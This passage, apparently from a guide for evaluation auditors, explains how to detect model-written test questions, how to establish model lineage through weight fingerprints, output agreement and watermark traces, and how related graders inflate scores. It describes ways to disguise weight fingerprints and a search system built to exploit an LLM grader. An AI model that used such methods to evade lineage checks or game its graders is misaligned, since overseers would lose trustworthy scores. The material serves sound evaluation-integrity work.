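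A strong model may be able to tell whether a person or an AI supplied the ideas in a text, even when the other wrote the prose. Desai and colleagues also asked detectors to judge the origin of the ideas and the prose separately. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, Opus 5.5 64% and Argon 30%. When a model wrote the prose from a person's ideas, Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a person 99.3% of the time. If this worked on exam questions, a detector could distinguish the Greek chemist whose questions Claude translated from a contractor who reworded Claude's questions by hand. But the documents in this research averaged 751 words, and a short question contains far fewer of its writer's choices to judge.

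### What a flag means for one question

Suppose a style test catches 80% of developer-derived questions and wrongly flags 2% of all others. The chance that a flagged question really is developer-derived also depends on how common such questions are. If $p$ is their share of the test, $h$ the hit rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate,

$$P(\text{developer-derived} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{hp}{hp + a(1-p)}$$

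For a test of 500 questions, this gives:

| | 5 are developer-derived (1%) | 100 are developer-derived (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 4 | 80 |
| False flags | About 10 | 8 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 29% | 91% |

When few questions are developer-derived, most flags are false, even though the test wrongly flags only 2% of the others. The auditor usually doesn't know the share of developer-derived questions in advance, since that is what she is trying to find out. A flag is therefore a reason to ask for drafts or search the log, but style alone can't establish a question's origin. An unflagged question may also be developer-derived. In the 20% case, the test misses 20 such questions, or about 5% of those it leaves unflagged.

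### Estimating the share in a whole test

The auditor can say more about the whole test, using the same kind of estimate as for an embedding search. If $f$ is the share of questions flagged, the developer-derived share is roughly

$$p = \frac{f - a}{h - a}$$

With 88 flags out of 500 questions, an estimated 20% of the test is developer-derived. Chance can't explain that many flags, because a test with no developer-derived questions would average 10 and rarely exceed 20. With 14 flags, the estimate is 1%, but such a test would produce at least 14 about 13% of the time, so 14 flags aren't enough to tell 1% from none.

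The estimate is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the test catches only 40% of developer-derived questions, 88 flags imply a share of 41% rather than 20%. If it instead wrongly flags 10% of the other questions, the same 88 flags imply a share of 11%.

She could also join several questions by the same writer into one text. Three to seven 30-word questions would match the length of the texts Ko and colleagues used. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a string of unrelated questions doesn't read like an essay, so she would have to measure the error rates again on joined questions of known origin. If the writer used the chatbot for only some of the questions, the joined text would also mix two styles.

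### Measuring false alarms on similar questions

False-alarm rates measured on other kinds of text are a poor guide to the rate on evaluation data. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged the prose of only one of 9,687 human-written documents as AI-written. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites an earlier detector that flagged up to 8% of genuine scientific abstracts. It also cites a finding that false alarms disproportionately affect non-native English speakers and scholars with a distinctive style.

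The auditor should therefore measure the rate on matched human-written questions, like the control set for an embedding search. The people who wrote them should have backgrounds similar to those of the contractor's writers, and the questions should go through the same editing. If she uses old exam papers, she should remove any dates, because an old date may make a detector more likely to classify a question as human-written.

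A small control set can't establish a very low false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of 300 human-written questions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if 1% of the test questions came from the developer's models and the detector caught 80% of them, only 45% of its flags would be correct.

The auditor also needs control questions from other companies' models, because human-written ones won't reveal that a detector confuses Kimi K3 with Claude. Suppose a contractor had Kimi K3 write 100 of the 500 questions and people write the rest, so that Claude wrote none. If the detector attributed 89% of Kimi K3's questions and 2% of the human ones to Claude, it would flag 97 questions. If she used only the false-alarm rate for human writing, the auditor would wrongly conclude that Claude wrote 22% of the test.

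## Finding out whether two models share an origin

An auditor testing a Claude model might learn that her questions came from Kimi K3, which writes like Claude. If Kimi learned from Claude, or if both were trained from the same base model, they may make the same mistakes, and an answer key written by one will then mark the other's mistakes as correct. A shared base can matter even when neither model descends from the other, as it did in the filtering experiments by Phang and colleagues.

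The contractor may not know the ancestry of the model she used. On Hugging Face, developers can name a model's parent in an optional field, and nobody checks what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the models there had no documented parentage.

### Inherited weights and distillation

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so two companies that fine-tune the same base model end up with similar weights. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from an existing one (the teacher) without inheriting its weights. The student can still pick up the teacher's mistakes, but comparing their weights won't show that they are related.

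Some models get their starting weights from one model and their training data from another. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the output of DeepSeek's R1. An auditor testing either R1 or a Qwen model shouldn't treat the distilled model as an independent question writer.

Most lineage tests were designed for ownership disputes, where it matters who copied whom. This matters less in an audit, because shared mistakes raise the audited model's score whichever model came first.

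### A fingerprint in the attention weights

If the auditor has the weights of both models, she can look for a pattern that survives further training. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use the attention weights. Attention is the part of each layer that relates a token to the tokens before it. It has four main matrices (grids of weights), called query, key, value and output. For each matrix $M$ in layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate the standard deviation of all its weights, which measures how widely they are spread:

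$$\sigma_\ell^M = \text{std}(M_\ell)$$

A model with 48 layers gives four curves of 48 points each. The researchers rescale each curve to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculate the correlation between the matching curves of two models. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves by interpolating between the points.

Here is an invented example for one matrix in a model with four layers:

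| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 1 |
| B, derived from A | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.996 |
| C, unrelated | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.5 |

B's weights are half as widely spread as A's, but the spread rises and falls across the layers in almost the same way. Real models have dozens of layers, which makes a high correlation less likely to arise by chance. However, the interpolation assumes that the curves are smooth, and if they are, neighbouring layers have similar values, so 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence.

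The pattern persisted in models whose ancestry is public. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and a version that NVIDIA fine-tuned had almost identical curves. A small Qwen model's curves also stayed similar when Alibaba converted it into a mixture of experts, a design that splits part of each layer into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Researchers call this conversion upcycling. Yoon and colleagues don't guarantee that the method works on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

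### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

The same paper accuses Huawei of upcycling a Qwen model without disclosing it. It compares Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Qwen2.5-14B and reports correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models in the study had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen, which make up most of the rest of each layer, also followed similar curves. Huawei's technical report describes training on 13 trillion tokens, so if the accusation is right, the fingerprint survived extensive further training.

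Huawei denied that it had derived Pangu from Qwen, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. They add that the accusers were anonymous, that the repository with the accusers' analysis went offline, and that no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

The similarity needs an explanation, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Some pairs within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9, so 0.927 is less exceptional than the 0.3 to 0.7 range suggests. Models that other teams had trained from scratch with the same dimensions as Qwen2.5-14B would be better controls. Saved copies of Pangu from the start of its training would be better still, because a model trained from scratch begins with random weights. An auditor testing Pangu doesn't need to wait for this evidence, because she can have a model other than Qwen write her questions.

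Bin Adil and Aamir describe two cases from 2024 in which outsiders uncovered misleading claims about a model's origin. Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Reflection-70B's makers marketed it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but people compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up.

### Calibrated verdicts from modelDNA

Each of these investigations depended on someone with the right skills choosing to spend time on it, but the tool modelDNA automates the work. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the roughly 15 gigabytes of weights and compares this data with 37 reference models. It combines the attention curves with three other measurements: a sample of individual weights, the small vectors that rescale signals between layers, and the singular values of some matrices, which measure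 how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions.

The tool uses a statistical model to turn these measurements into a probability that the two models are related. If one measurement is unavailable, the tool fills in its average for unrelated models, so missing data can't count as evidence of descent. The tool reports a relationship only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the verdict is "same family, unresolved".

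Bin Adil and Aamir tested 13 models whose parents had been documented by the models' makers. The tool picked the right parent every time, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached a probability of 0.90. Even if those pairs were independent, this result would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8%. The paper describes the unresolved band as empty, but the highest-scoring unrelated pair had a probability of 0.66, which falls inside it.

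The thresholds are high because the tool's makers consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship between models. For an auditor choosing a model to write her questions, a missed relationship is worse. She loses little by rejecting an unrelated model, but accepting a related one could spoil the test. She should treat an inconclusive result as a reason to choose another model.

A "no match" verdict doesn't prove independence either. The tool gave that verdict for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The accompanying report mentioned the different number of layers, but the verdict alone would have misled an auditor.

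Some models have several parents because people merge models by averaging their weights. The tool can estimate each parent's share, since a merged model's sampled weights should be close to a weighted average of the parents' samples:

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $y$ is the merged model's sample, $x_i$ is the sample from parent $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that parent's share. For Monarch-7B, whose maker published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the tool classified the case as ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar. It also needs a list of possible parents, and it gives misleading shares if the true parents aren't on it. With the right list, an auditor could discover that one-third of a question-writing model comes from the audited developer's models.

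The audited developer may not want to hand over its weights. A modelDNA fingerprint is only about 1.5 megabytes, so the developer could supply that instead. The auditor would have to check that the fingerprint came from the audited model, for example by watching the developer's staff produce it.

### Comparing disguised weights

Someone who copies a model can disguise its weights without changing its answers by shuffling the units inside a layer. The order of the units doesn't affect the output as long as their connections move with them. But the weights no longer line up with the original's, so comparing them directly no longer works. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled the units in Llama 2's chat version, and the cosine similarity between its weights and the base model's fell by 0.993, nearly the full distance from 1 to 0.

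Shuffling the units doesn't affect their own method. In most language models, each block adds a correction to the signal passing through it. In the simplest case, a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reads the signal and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ writes the correction back. The method multiplies the two to get a square matrix, $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. Shuffling reorders the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ in the same way, so $M$ stays the same.

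Training also gives $M$ a roughly constant component along its diagonal, even in unrelated models. The method subtracts it:

$$R = M - \frac{\text{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

where $\text{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal, $d$ is the number of rows, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If $M$ has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), the diagonal averages −2, and subtracting it leaves (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The method calculates the cosine similarity between these remainders for each pair of matching blocks in the two models, and the average is the lineage score. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

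Thakur and Khoury report these average scores for small models with about 30 million parameters:

| How the second model was made | Score |
|---|---|
| Storing the original's weights less precisely | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning the original | 0.980 |
| Removing 30% to 70% of the original's weights | 0.937 |
| Distilling the original into a new model | 0.002 |
| Training independently | 0.003 |

They also compared Llama 2 with larger public models. Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna, a fine-tuned version, both scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with similar dimensions scored at most 0.0004. This is a far better control group than the one in the Pangu dispute, but with seven controls, ranking alone can't support a p-value below 1/8, even though CodeLlama's score was more than 800 times the highest control's.

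The method can only compare models with the same number of layers and the same width. An attacker can also defeat it. In one experiment on a small network, an attack designed to erase the signature lowered the score to the threshold for unrelated models and reduced performance by 1.5%. Getting the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

Thakur and Khoury deliberately define a distilled student model as unrelated to its teacher, which suits an ownership dispute over copied weights. An auditor using the same definition could clear a question-writing model that had learned its answers from the audited model, so a low score rules out only inherited weights.

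A company could also name a false parent to make its model look independent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for such false claims. It subtracts the child's weights from the claimed parent's and adds the result to the parent's starting weights, which creates a third model. If the claim is true, the knowledge in the child and the third model should together account for the parent's. Passing is necessary for real descent but doesn't prove it. The auditor would also need the parent's starting weights, which companies rarely publish.

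### Testing descent through answers alone

An auditor who can only query the models can test whether they agree unusually often. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same short random texts and record the most likely next token. They avoid texts with an obvious continuation, because any two models would agree on those. For $T$ prompts, the agreement between models $f$ and $g$ is

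$$\mu = \frac{\text{number of prompts on which } f \text{ and } g \text{ choose the same token}}{T}$$

No fixed level of agreement proves descent, so the test also measures how often $g$ agrees with unrelated control models. It reports a relationship only if $f$ agrees with $g$ significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose the suspected relative agrees with the audited model on 40% of 1,000 prompts, and the closest of ten controls agrees on 34%. The difference is 2.8 standard errors (p = 0.003). With ten comparisons, the strictest threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, so the result is significant. With only 300 prompts, the same percentages would give p = 0.06, and the test would miss the relationship.

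Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real relationships (its recall). Most models in the collections descended from another one, so precision would probably be lower in a search where relatives are rare. Precision was close to 100% when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, which is the usual situation in an audit.

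Using more prompts reveals more distant relatives but also produces more false matches, because unrelated models trained on similar data may agree slightly more often than the controls do. The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, precision was 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller and more varied ones. A test of two chemistry models therefore needs other chemistry models as controls.

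The auditor also has to keep possible shared ancestors out of the control group. Suppose the audited model and the question writer both come from a base model, B. If B is one of the controls, the audited model may agree with B more often than with the question writer, and the test will show no relationship. The auditor should instead test B as a possible parent of each model.

Distillation may leave too faint a trace for this test to detect. In the small models that Thakur and Khoury trained, it raised the agreement between student and teacher by only 1.4 percentage points. If agreement is around 40%, the test needs about 6,600 prompts for a difference that small to reach the 5% threshold, even against a single control. Larger students that train on much more of the teacher's text may agree with it more often.

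### Reconstructing a family tree

Output agreement is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-Edge, a method that can show this. It requires the probabilities the models assign to text the tester supplies. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the model assign higher probability to examples of that task, and its descendants inherit part of the increase.

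For a possible parent $f$ and child $m$, let $\delta_\tau$ be the average difference between the log-probabilities that $m$ and $f$ assign to each token in examples of task $\tau$. If $f$ is the true parent, $m$ has trained on one more task than $f$, so one difference should be large and the others close to zero. The score is the largest difference minus the bigger of two numbers, the second-largest difference and the size of the lowest one:

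$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\left(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\right)$$

In this invented example, a base model learns to summarise and then learns mathematics, which produces model $m$. Someone later trains $m$ on translation.

| Possible parent of $m$ | Mathematics | Summaries | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summarising model (true parent) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.55 |
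| The base model | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| The translation model | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.50 | −0.48 |

TRACE-Edge scores every pair of models in both directions and finds the tree with the highest total score. Ogawa and colleagues tested it on 25 trees of seven or nine models, grown from base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. TRACE-Edge identified the right parent for 74% of the models, compared with about 17% for guessing in the smaller trees. But that result required the examples used in fine-tuning. With other examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 55.8%. In the trees grown from the 8-billion-parameter model it was 23.3%, lower than the 33.3% that would have come from naming the base model as every model's parent.

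The method also assumes that all the models belong to one tree and that the tester knows which tasks they trained on. An auditor therefore can't use it to find out whether two models are related, which is her main question. Once she knows they are related, it might help her find out how much fine-tuning they have in common.

### Sizes of the models tested

None of these experiments tested a closed frontier model against a known relative.

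| Method | Access required | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Attention curves (Yoon and colleagues) | Weights | 72 billion parameters |
| modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Part of the weights | 10.7 billion |
| Centred signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | Weights, with matching dimensions | 8 billion |
| Output agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers | 4 billion |
| TRACE-Edge (Ogawa and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 8 billion |

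For methods that use weights, access is probably a bigger obstacle than model size. Yoon and colleagues expect their fingerprint to become more reliable as models grow, because each matrix contains more numbers. The test of output agreement is harder to extrapolate to frontier models, which may agree more often whatever their origin. That would make related models harder to identify. Companies also add hidden instructions to the text that users send to a chatbot, and those could change the next token. A result from a 4-billion-parameter model that researchers ran on their own computers may therefore not apply to a commercial chatbot.

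### Traces of watermarked text

A watermark can reveal distillation, which weight comparisons miss. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine which next tokens the watermark makes more likely. A student model trained on enough watermarked text learns a slight preference for the same tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) shows how to detect this preference. "Radioactive" text is text that leaves a trace in models trained on it.

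The watermark's trace is usually too weak to find in the student's ordinary writing. If the tester can run the student directly, she feeds it marked text from the teacher, records the token it predicts at each position, and uses the key to count how many of those tokens the watermark favours. In the main experiments, the watermark favoured a quarter of the vocabulary at each step. Out of a million distinct predictions, a student that never trained on marked text should therefore pick about 250,000 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 433. If it picks 252,500, the share is only 25.25%, but the excess is 5.8 standard deviations, and an excess at least that large would occur by chance about four times in a billion.

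The tester counts repeated combinations of tokens only once, as when pooling watermark scores across questions. The tester also has to skip combinations that have already appeared in the text the student is reading, since the student could copy those.

The researchers had Llama 2's chat version write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model, the student, on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. When marked text made up only 5% of the training data, the test detected it with p below 0.00001. The tester doesn't need to know exactly which texts the student was trained on. In one trial at that 5% level, only 0.1% of the text the tester gave the student had been in its training data, and p was still typically about one in 600,000.

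Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, repeated the idea with worked solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a student model with 3 billion parameters on watermarked solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. About 2,000 solutions were enough for each of the three watermarks they tried, including SynthID-Text, to leave a trace in the student. For TextSeal's own watermark, p was about $10^{-110}$. These conditions favoured detection, because the tester fed the student the same solutions it had trained on.

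Only the holder of the teacher's key can run the test. If an auditor suspects that the question writer learned from the audited model, she needs the audited developer's help. If the audited model may have learned from the question writer, she needs the key from the question writer's developer. If both models may have learned from a third company's model, she needs that company's key.

A positive watermark test doesn't prove deliberate distillation, any more than a similar style does. An auditor can accept that uncertainty, because the student may have learned the teacher's mistakes whether or not the distillation was deliberate. A negative result is weaker evidence, since the student may have trained on text that predates the watermark or that someone had reworded. The same limits would apply if Anthropic used the test to support its accusation that Moonshot and Zhipu distilled Claude.

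### Traces of another model's scores

A student can also learn from a model without seeing any of its text. In some training methods, the student writes several answers, another model scores them, and the student learns to write more like the high-scoring answers. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides a trace in the scores. The scoring model raises a good answer's score by 5% of the scale if the answer makes a particular harmless choice, such as one style of quotation mark or one way of organising a program, and lowers it by 5% if the answer makes the opposite choice. On a 100-point scale, two answers that both deserve 80 would get 85 with the favoured choice and 75 with the opposite one.

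After many rounds, the student makes the preferred choices more often. When GPT-6 Astra scored a student with 30 billion parameters, the student made the preferred choices more often than one trained on ordinary scores, by 14.8 to 19.1 percentage points in programming answers and 8.9 to 11.6 points in mathematics. To detect this, the tester asks the student new questions and compares its choices with those of reference models that never received the marked scores.

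The test detected all eight models that had trained on marked scores and flagged none of the 40 controls. Li and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but zero false alarms in 40 controls is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. The p-value formula is the same as for canary strings, so a p-value below 1% requires at least 100 reference models. The company that provides the scores also has to plant the preferences before training begins, so an auditor can't use the method on unmarked scores.

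These experiments also show that a model can acquire another model's preferences through scores alone. A company might truthfully tell an auditor that it never trained on the audited developer's text, even though the developer's model scored every answer the company's model wrote in training. The auditor should therefore ask which models supplied the scores as well as the text.

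## Graders related to the model they grade

An auditor who knows which models are related can use that knowledge to choose a grader. Suppose she has a Claude model compare free-form answers about laboratory safety from another Claude model and a rival model, and the grader prefers the Claude answers 60% of the time. The preference is justified if those answers are better, but the grader may also favor them because they resemble what it would have written. Self-preference is the credit a model gives its own answers beyond what their quality deserves. It is separate from self-bias, which comes from model-written questions and answer keys, though one test can have both.

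### Showing the same answer to different graders

A model's high opinion of its own answers proves little, because the best model's answers deserve a high opinion. Researchers therefore compare how different graders treat the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. They used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The measure for model $j$ is

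$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

where $r_{kj}$ is the rank that grader $k$ gives model $j$'s answer, and 1 is best. If the other seven graders place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it third, $D$ is 1. A model gains nothing here by writing well, because the other graders then rank its answers highly too.

$D$ averaged 1.22 positions, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. The effect persisted when the graders had no list of criteria, and telling them who wrote each answer reduced $D$ by only 0.09. In simulated consultations with patients, $D$ was about half as large (0.53 to 0.62).

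The 1.22 slightly overstates how far a grader departs from a neutral one, because each of the other graders also moves its own answer up, which pushes the rest down. If every grader lifts its own answer by $d$ positions, the other seven fall by $d/7$ on average, so $D = 8d/7$, and 1.22 corresponds to a lift of about 1.07. However, the seven "outside" graders include another model from the same company, which may favour the answer too, and that would lower the measured difference.

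The measure also can't show which judgment is correct. A model that has learned a wrong dose will include it in an answer and later approve it when grading. That approval comes from a shared error rather than a preference for a familiar style, but either one makes an audit score too high.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders also favour other models from their own family. It used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no model graded its own answers. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 62% support and the other families' answers 46%, which looks like a large bias. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the other families' answers 50.1%, which looks like no bias.

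Qwen wrote the best answers, with 54.4% support from the other three graders, and Yi the worst, with 42.1%. On the same answers, the Qwen and Yi graders each gave their own family 7.6 points more support than the other graders did. The Gemma grader gave its own family 8.4 points more and the Llama grader 3.4. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't shrink the effect, but the two human annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they may have missed some differences in quality.

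Familiar wording is a likely cause of the family effect. The graders gave each token in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the family effect fell by 61%, though they don't claim that familiarity causes that share of it.

Other controls give different results. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a grader may choose wrong answers to hard questions whichever model wrote them. The paper therefore compares how often a grader prefers its own wrong answer with how often the grader prefers a similar model's wrong answer. If the figures were 60% and 55%, only the difference of five percentage points would count as self-preference.

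*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that apparent self-preference disappears once controls are applied. Before controls, the gap between a grader's scores for its own answers and for others' ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model. These results conflict with the medical study, in which all eight graders favoured themselves on identical answers. The effect probably depends on the task and the controls, so an auditor can't take its size from a published average.

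The auditor also has to choose the standard of quality carefully. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as "gold" graders. If those models share the tested grader's preferences, the comparison won't reveal those preferences.

### Preference leakage

A grader can also favour a model from another company if that model learned from the grader's relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study a student model trained on text from a generator. Leakage occurs when the grader inflates the student's scores because the grader and the generator are related. If $S_J(y)$ is the score that a related grader $J$ gives the student's answer $y$, and $J'$ is an equally able but unrelated grader, leakage means that on average

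$$\mathbb{E}[S_J(y)] > \mathbb{E}[S_{J'}(y)]$$

The grader and the generator count as related if they are the same model, one was fine-tuned or distilled from the other, or they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT. The student, which is the model trained on the generator's output, may have a different name, maker and base model. If Kimi K3 did learn from Claude's output, a Claude grader could overrate it.

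In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. Pairs of these fine-tuned "student" models then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three models that had generated the training answers picked the winners.

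Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that generator $i$'s student wins when model $j$ grades. The leakage score for two generators simplifies to

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - W_{ij}}{W_{ii} + W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - W_{ji}}{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o graded but in only 36.8% when Gemini graded, so changing the grader changed the winner. For GPT-4o's student, the fraction is (55.1 − 36.8)/(55.1 + 36.8), or 19.9%. Gemini's student won 63.2% when Gemini graded and 44.9% when GPT-4o graded, which gives 16.9%. The average of the two fractions is 18.4%.

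| Generators, also used as graders | Mistral, Arena-Hard (%) | Mistral, AlpacaEval (%) | Qwen, Arena-Hard (%) | Qwen, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that either grader is fair, because the formula measures disagreement between two graders and gives zero if both share the same bias. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions, Gemini turned out to favour its students most, GPT-4o less and Llama least.

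Leakage weakened as the relationship became more distant. These averages over the two benchmarks use the Mistral students and data that came originally from GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between generator and grader | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Generator had learned from the grader's output, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Generator had learned from the grader's output, different prompts | 22.3 |
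| Same family, similar version | 8.9 |
| Same family, older version | 2.8 |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model learned from GPT-4o or Gemini and then wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. The preference remained almost as strong after these two rounds of distillation. Using an older grader from the same company reduced the preference far more, although an older model may grade less accurately.

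The score also rose with the share of the generator's text in the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that text and filled the rest with human writing or answers from a mixture of other models. They found no threshold below which leakage stopped, so an auditor can't dismiss the risk just because a developer used only a little synthetic data.

Smaller students showed more leakage, and the smallest model in each of the three families compared had the highest score. Memorised test items, by contrast, usually cause more trouble in larger models, which remember more. The researchers suggest that small models mainly pick up repeated surface features, such as formatting. Size doesn't explain differences between families, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen students had higher average scores than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral ones. Frontier models are far larger than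 either, so these percentages may not apply to them.

The average score was 23.6% when the student trained on text the generators wrote, but 5.2% when the generators only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, and higher on writing and programming.

Asking a grader whether its own student wrote an answer doesn't reveal the problem, because graders were right between 30% and 53% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. The answers did contain traces of their origin, since a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

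Removing those traces helped in one experiment, where another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human judgments, neither paraphrasing nor telling GPT-4 to be impartial reduced its bias. A correction estimated from a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3. An auditor who has to use a related grader therefore needs examples to measure and correct its bias.

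### A search system built to please its grader

Search researchers have tested what happens when a system resembles its grader. In 2024, TREC, the programme Soboroff works for, ranked 75 search systems twice, once using human assessors and once using Umbrela, a tool in which an LLM grades how relevant each passage is. The two rankings disagreed on the order of about 5.5% of pairs of systems (a Kendall's τ of 0.89, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders).

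Upadhyay and colleagues, who reported the result, concluded that automatic grades could replace human ones. Their argument is worth taking seriously because the queries were new, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers, and because an LLM can grade far more passages than people can.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that weak systems make agreement look better than it is, because any grader can recognise them as weak. Among the 20 best systems by human judgment, τ fell to 0.51, and the rankings disagreed on 24% of pairs.

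Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit the automatic grader. It collected the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them using a published prompt, and had the model compare the best ones in pairs. The system came 5th under Umbrela and 28th under human judgment. People had judged only 27 queries, so chance may explain part of the drop, but the team had designed the system to rank higher under Umbrela than under human judgment.

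Resembling the grader can also improve a system. Another entry used LLM grades to reorder the organisers' baseline ranking. The reordering moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd place under Umbrela and from 9th to 4th under human judgment. LLM relevance grades are often right, so developers will keep building them into their systems.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system did so. They reordered all the rankings using Umbrela's grades and scored the results with the same grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on people's judgments. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that Umbrela and people ordered differently rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, τ was −0.40, meaning seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders.

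This is an extreme case, because the same grades were used for both ranking and scoring. Humans also rated the best systems nearly equal after the reordering, which makes their order unstable, so the inflated scores are stronger evidence than the scrambled order.

Inflated scores also matter more in audits, because an auditor often has to decide whether one model meets a fixed standard. A grader that adds ten points to every score would still rank the models correctly, but it could pass a model that falls short. Agreement on rankings can also hide disagreement on single answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) cites a study of chatbots in which the rankings matched perfectly but agreement on individual labels was between 0.12 and 0.61.

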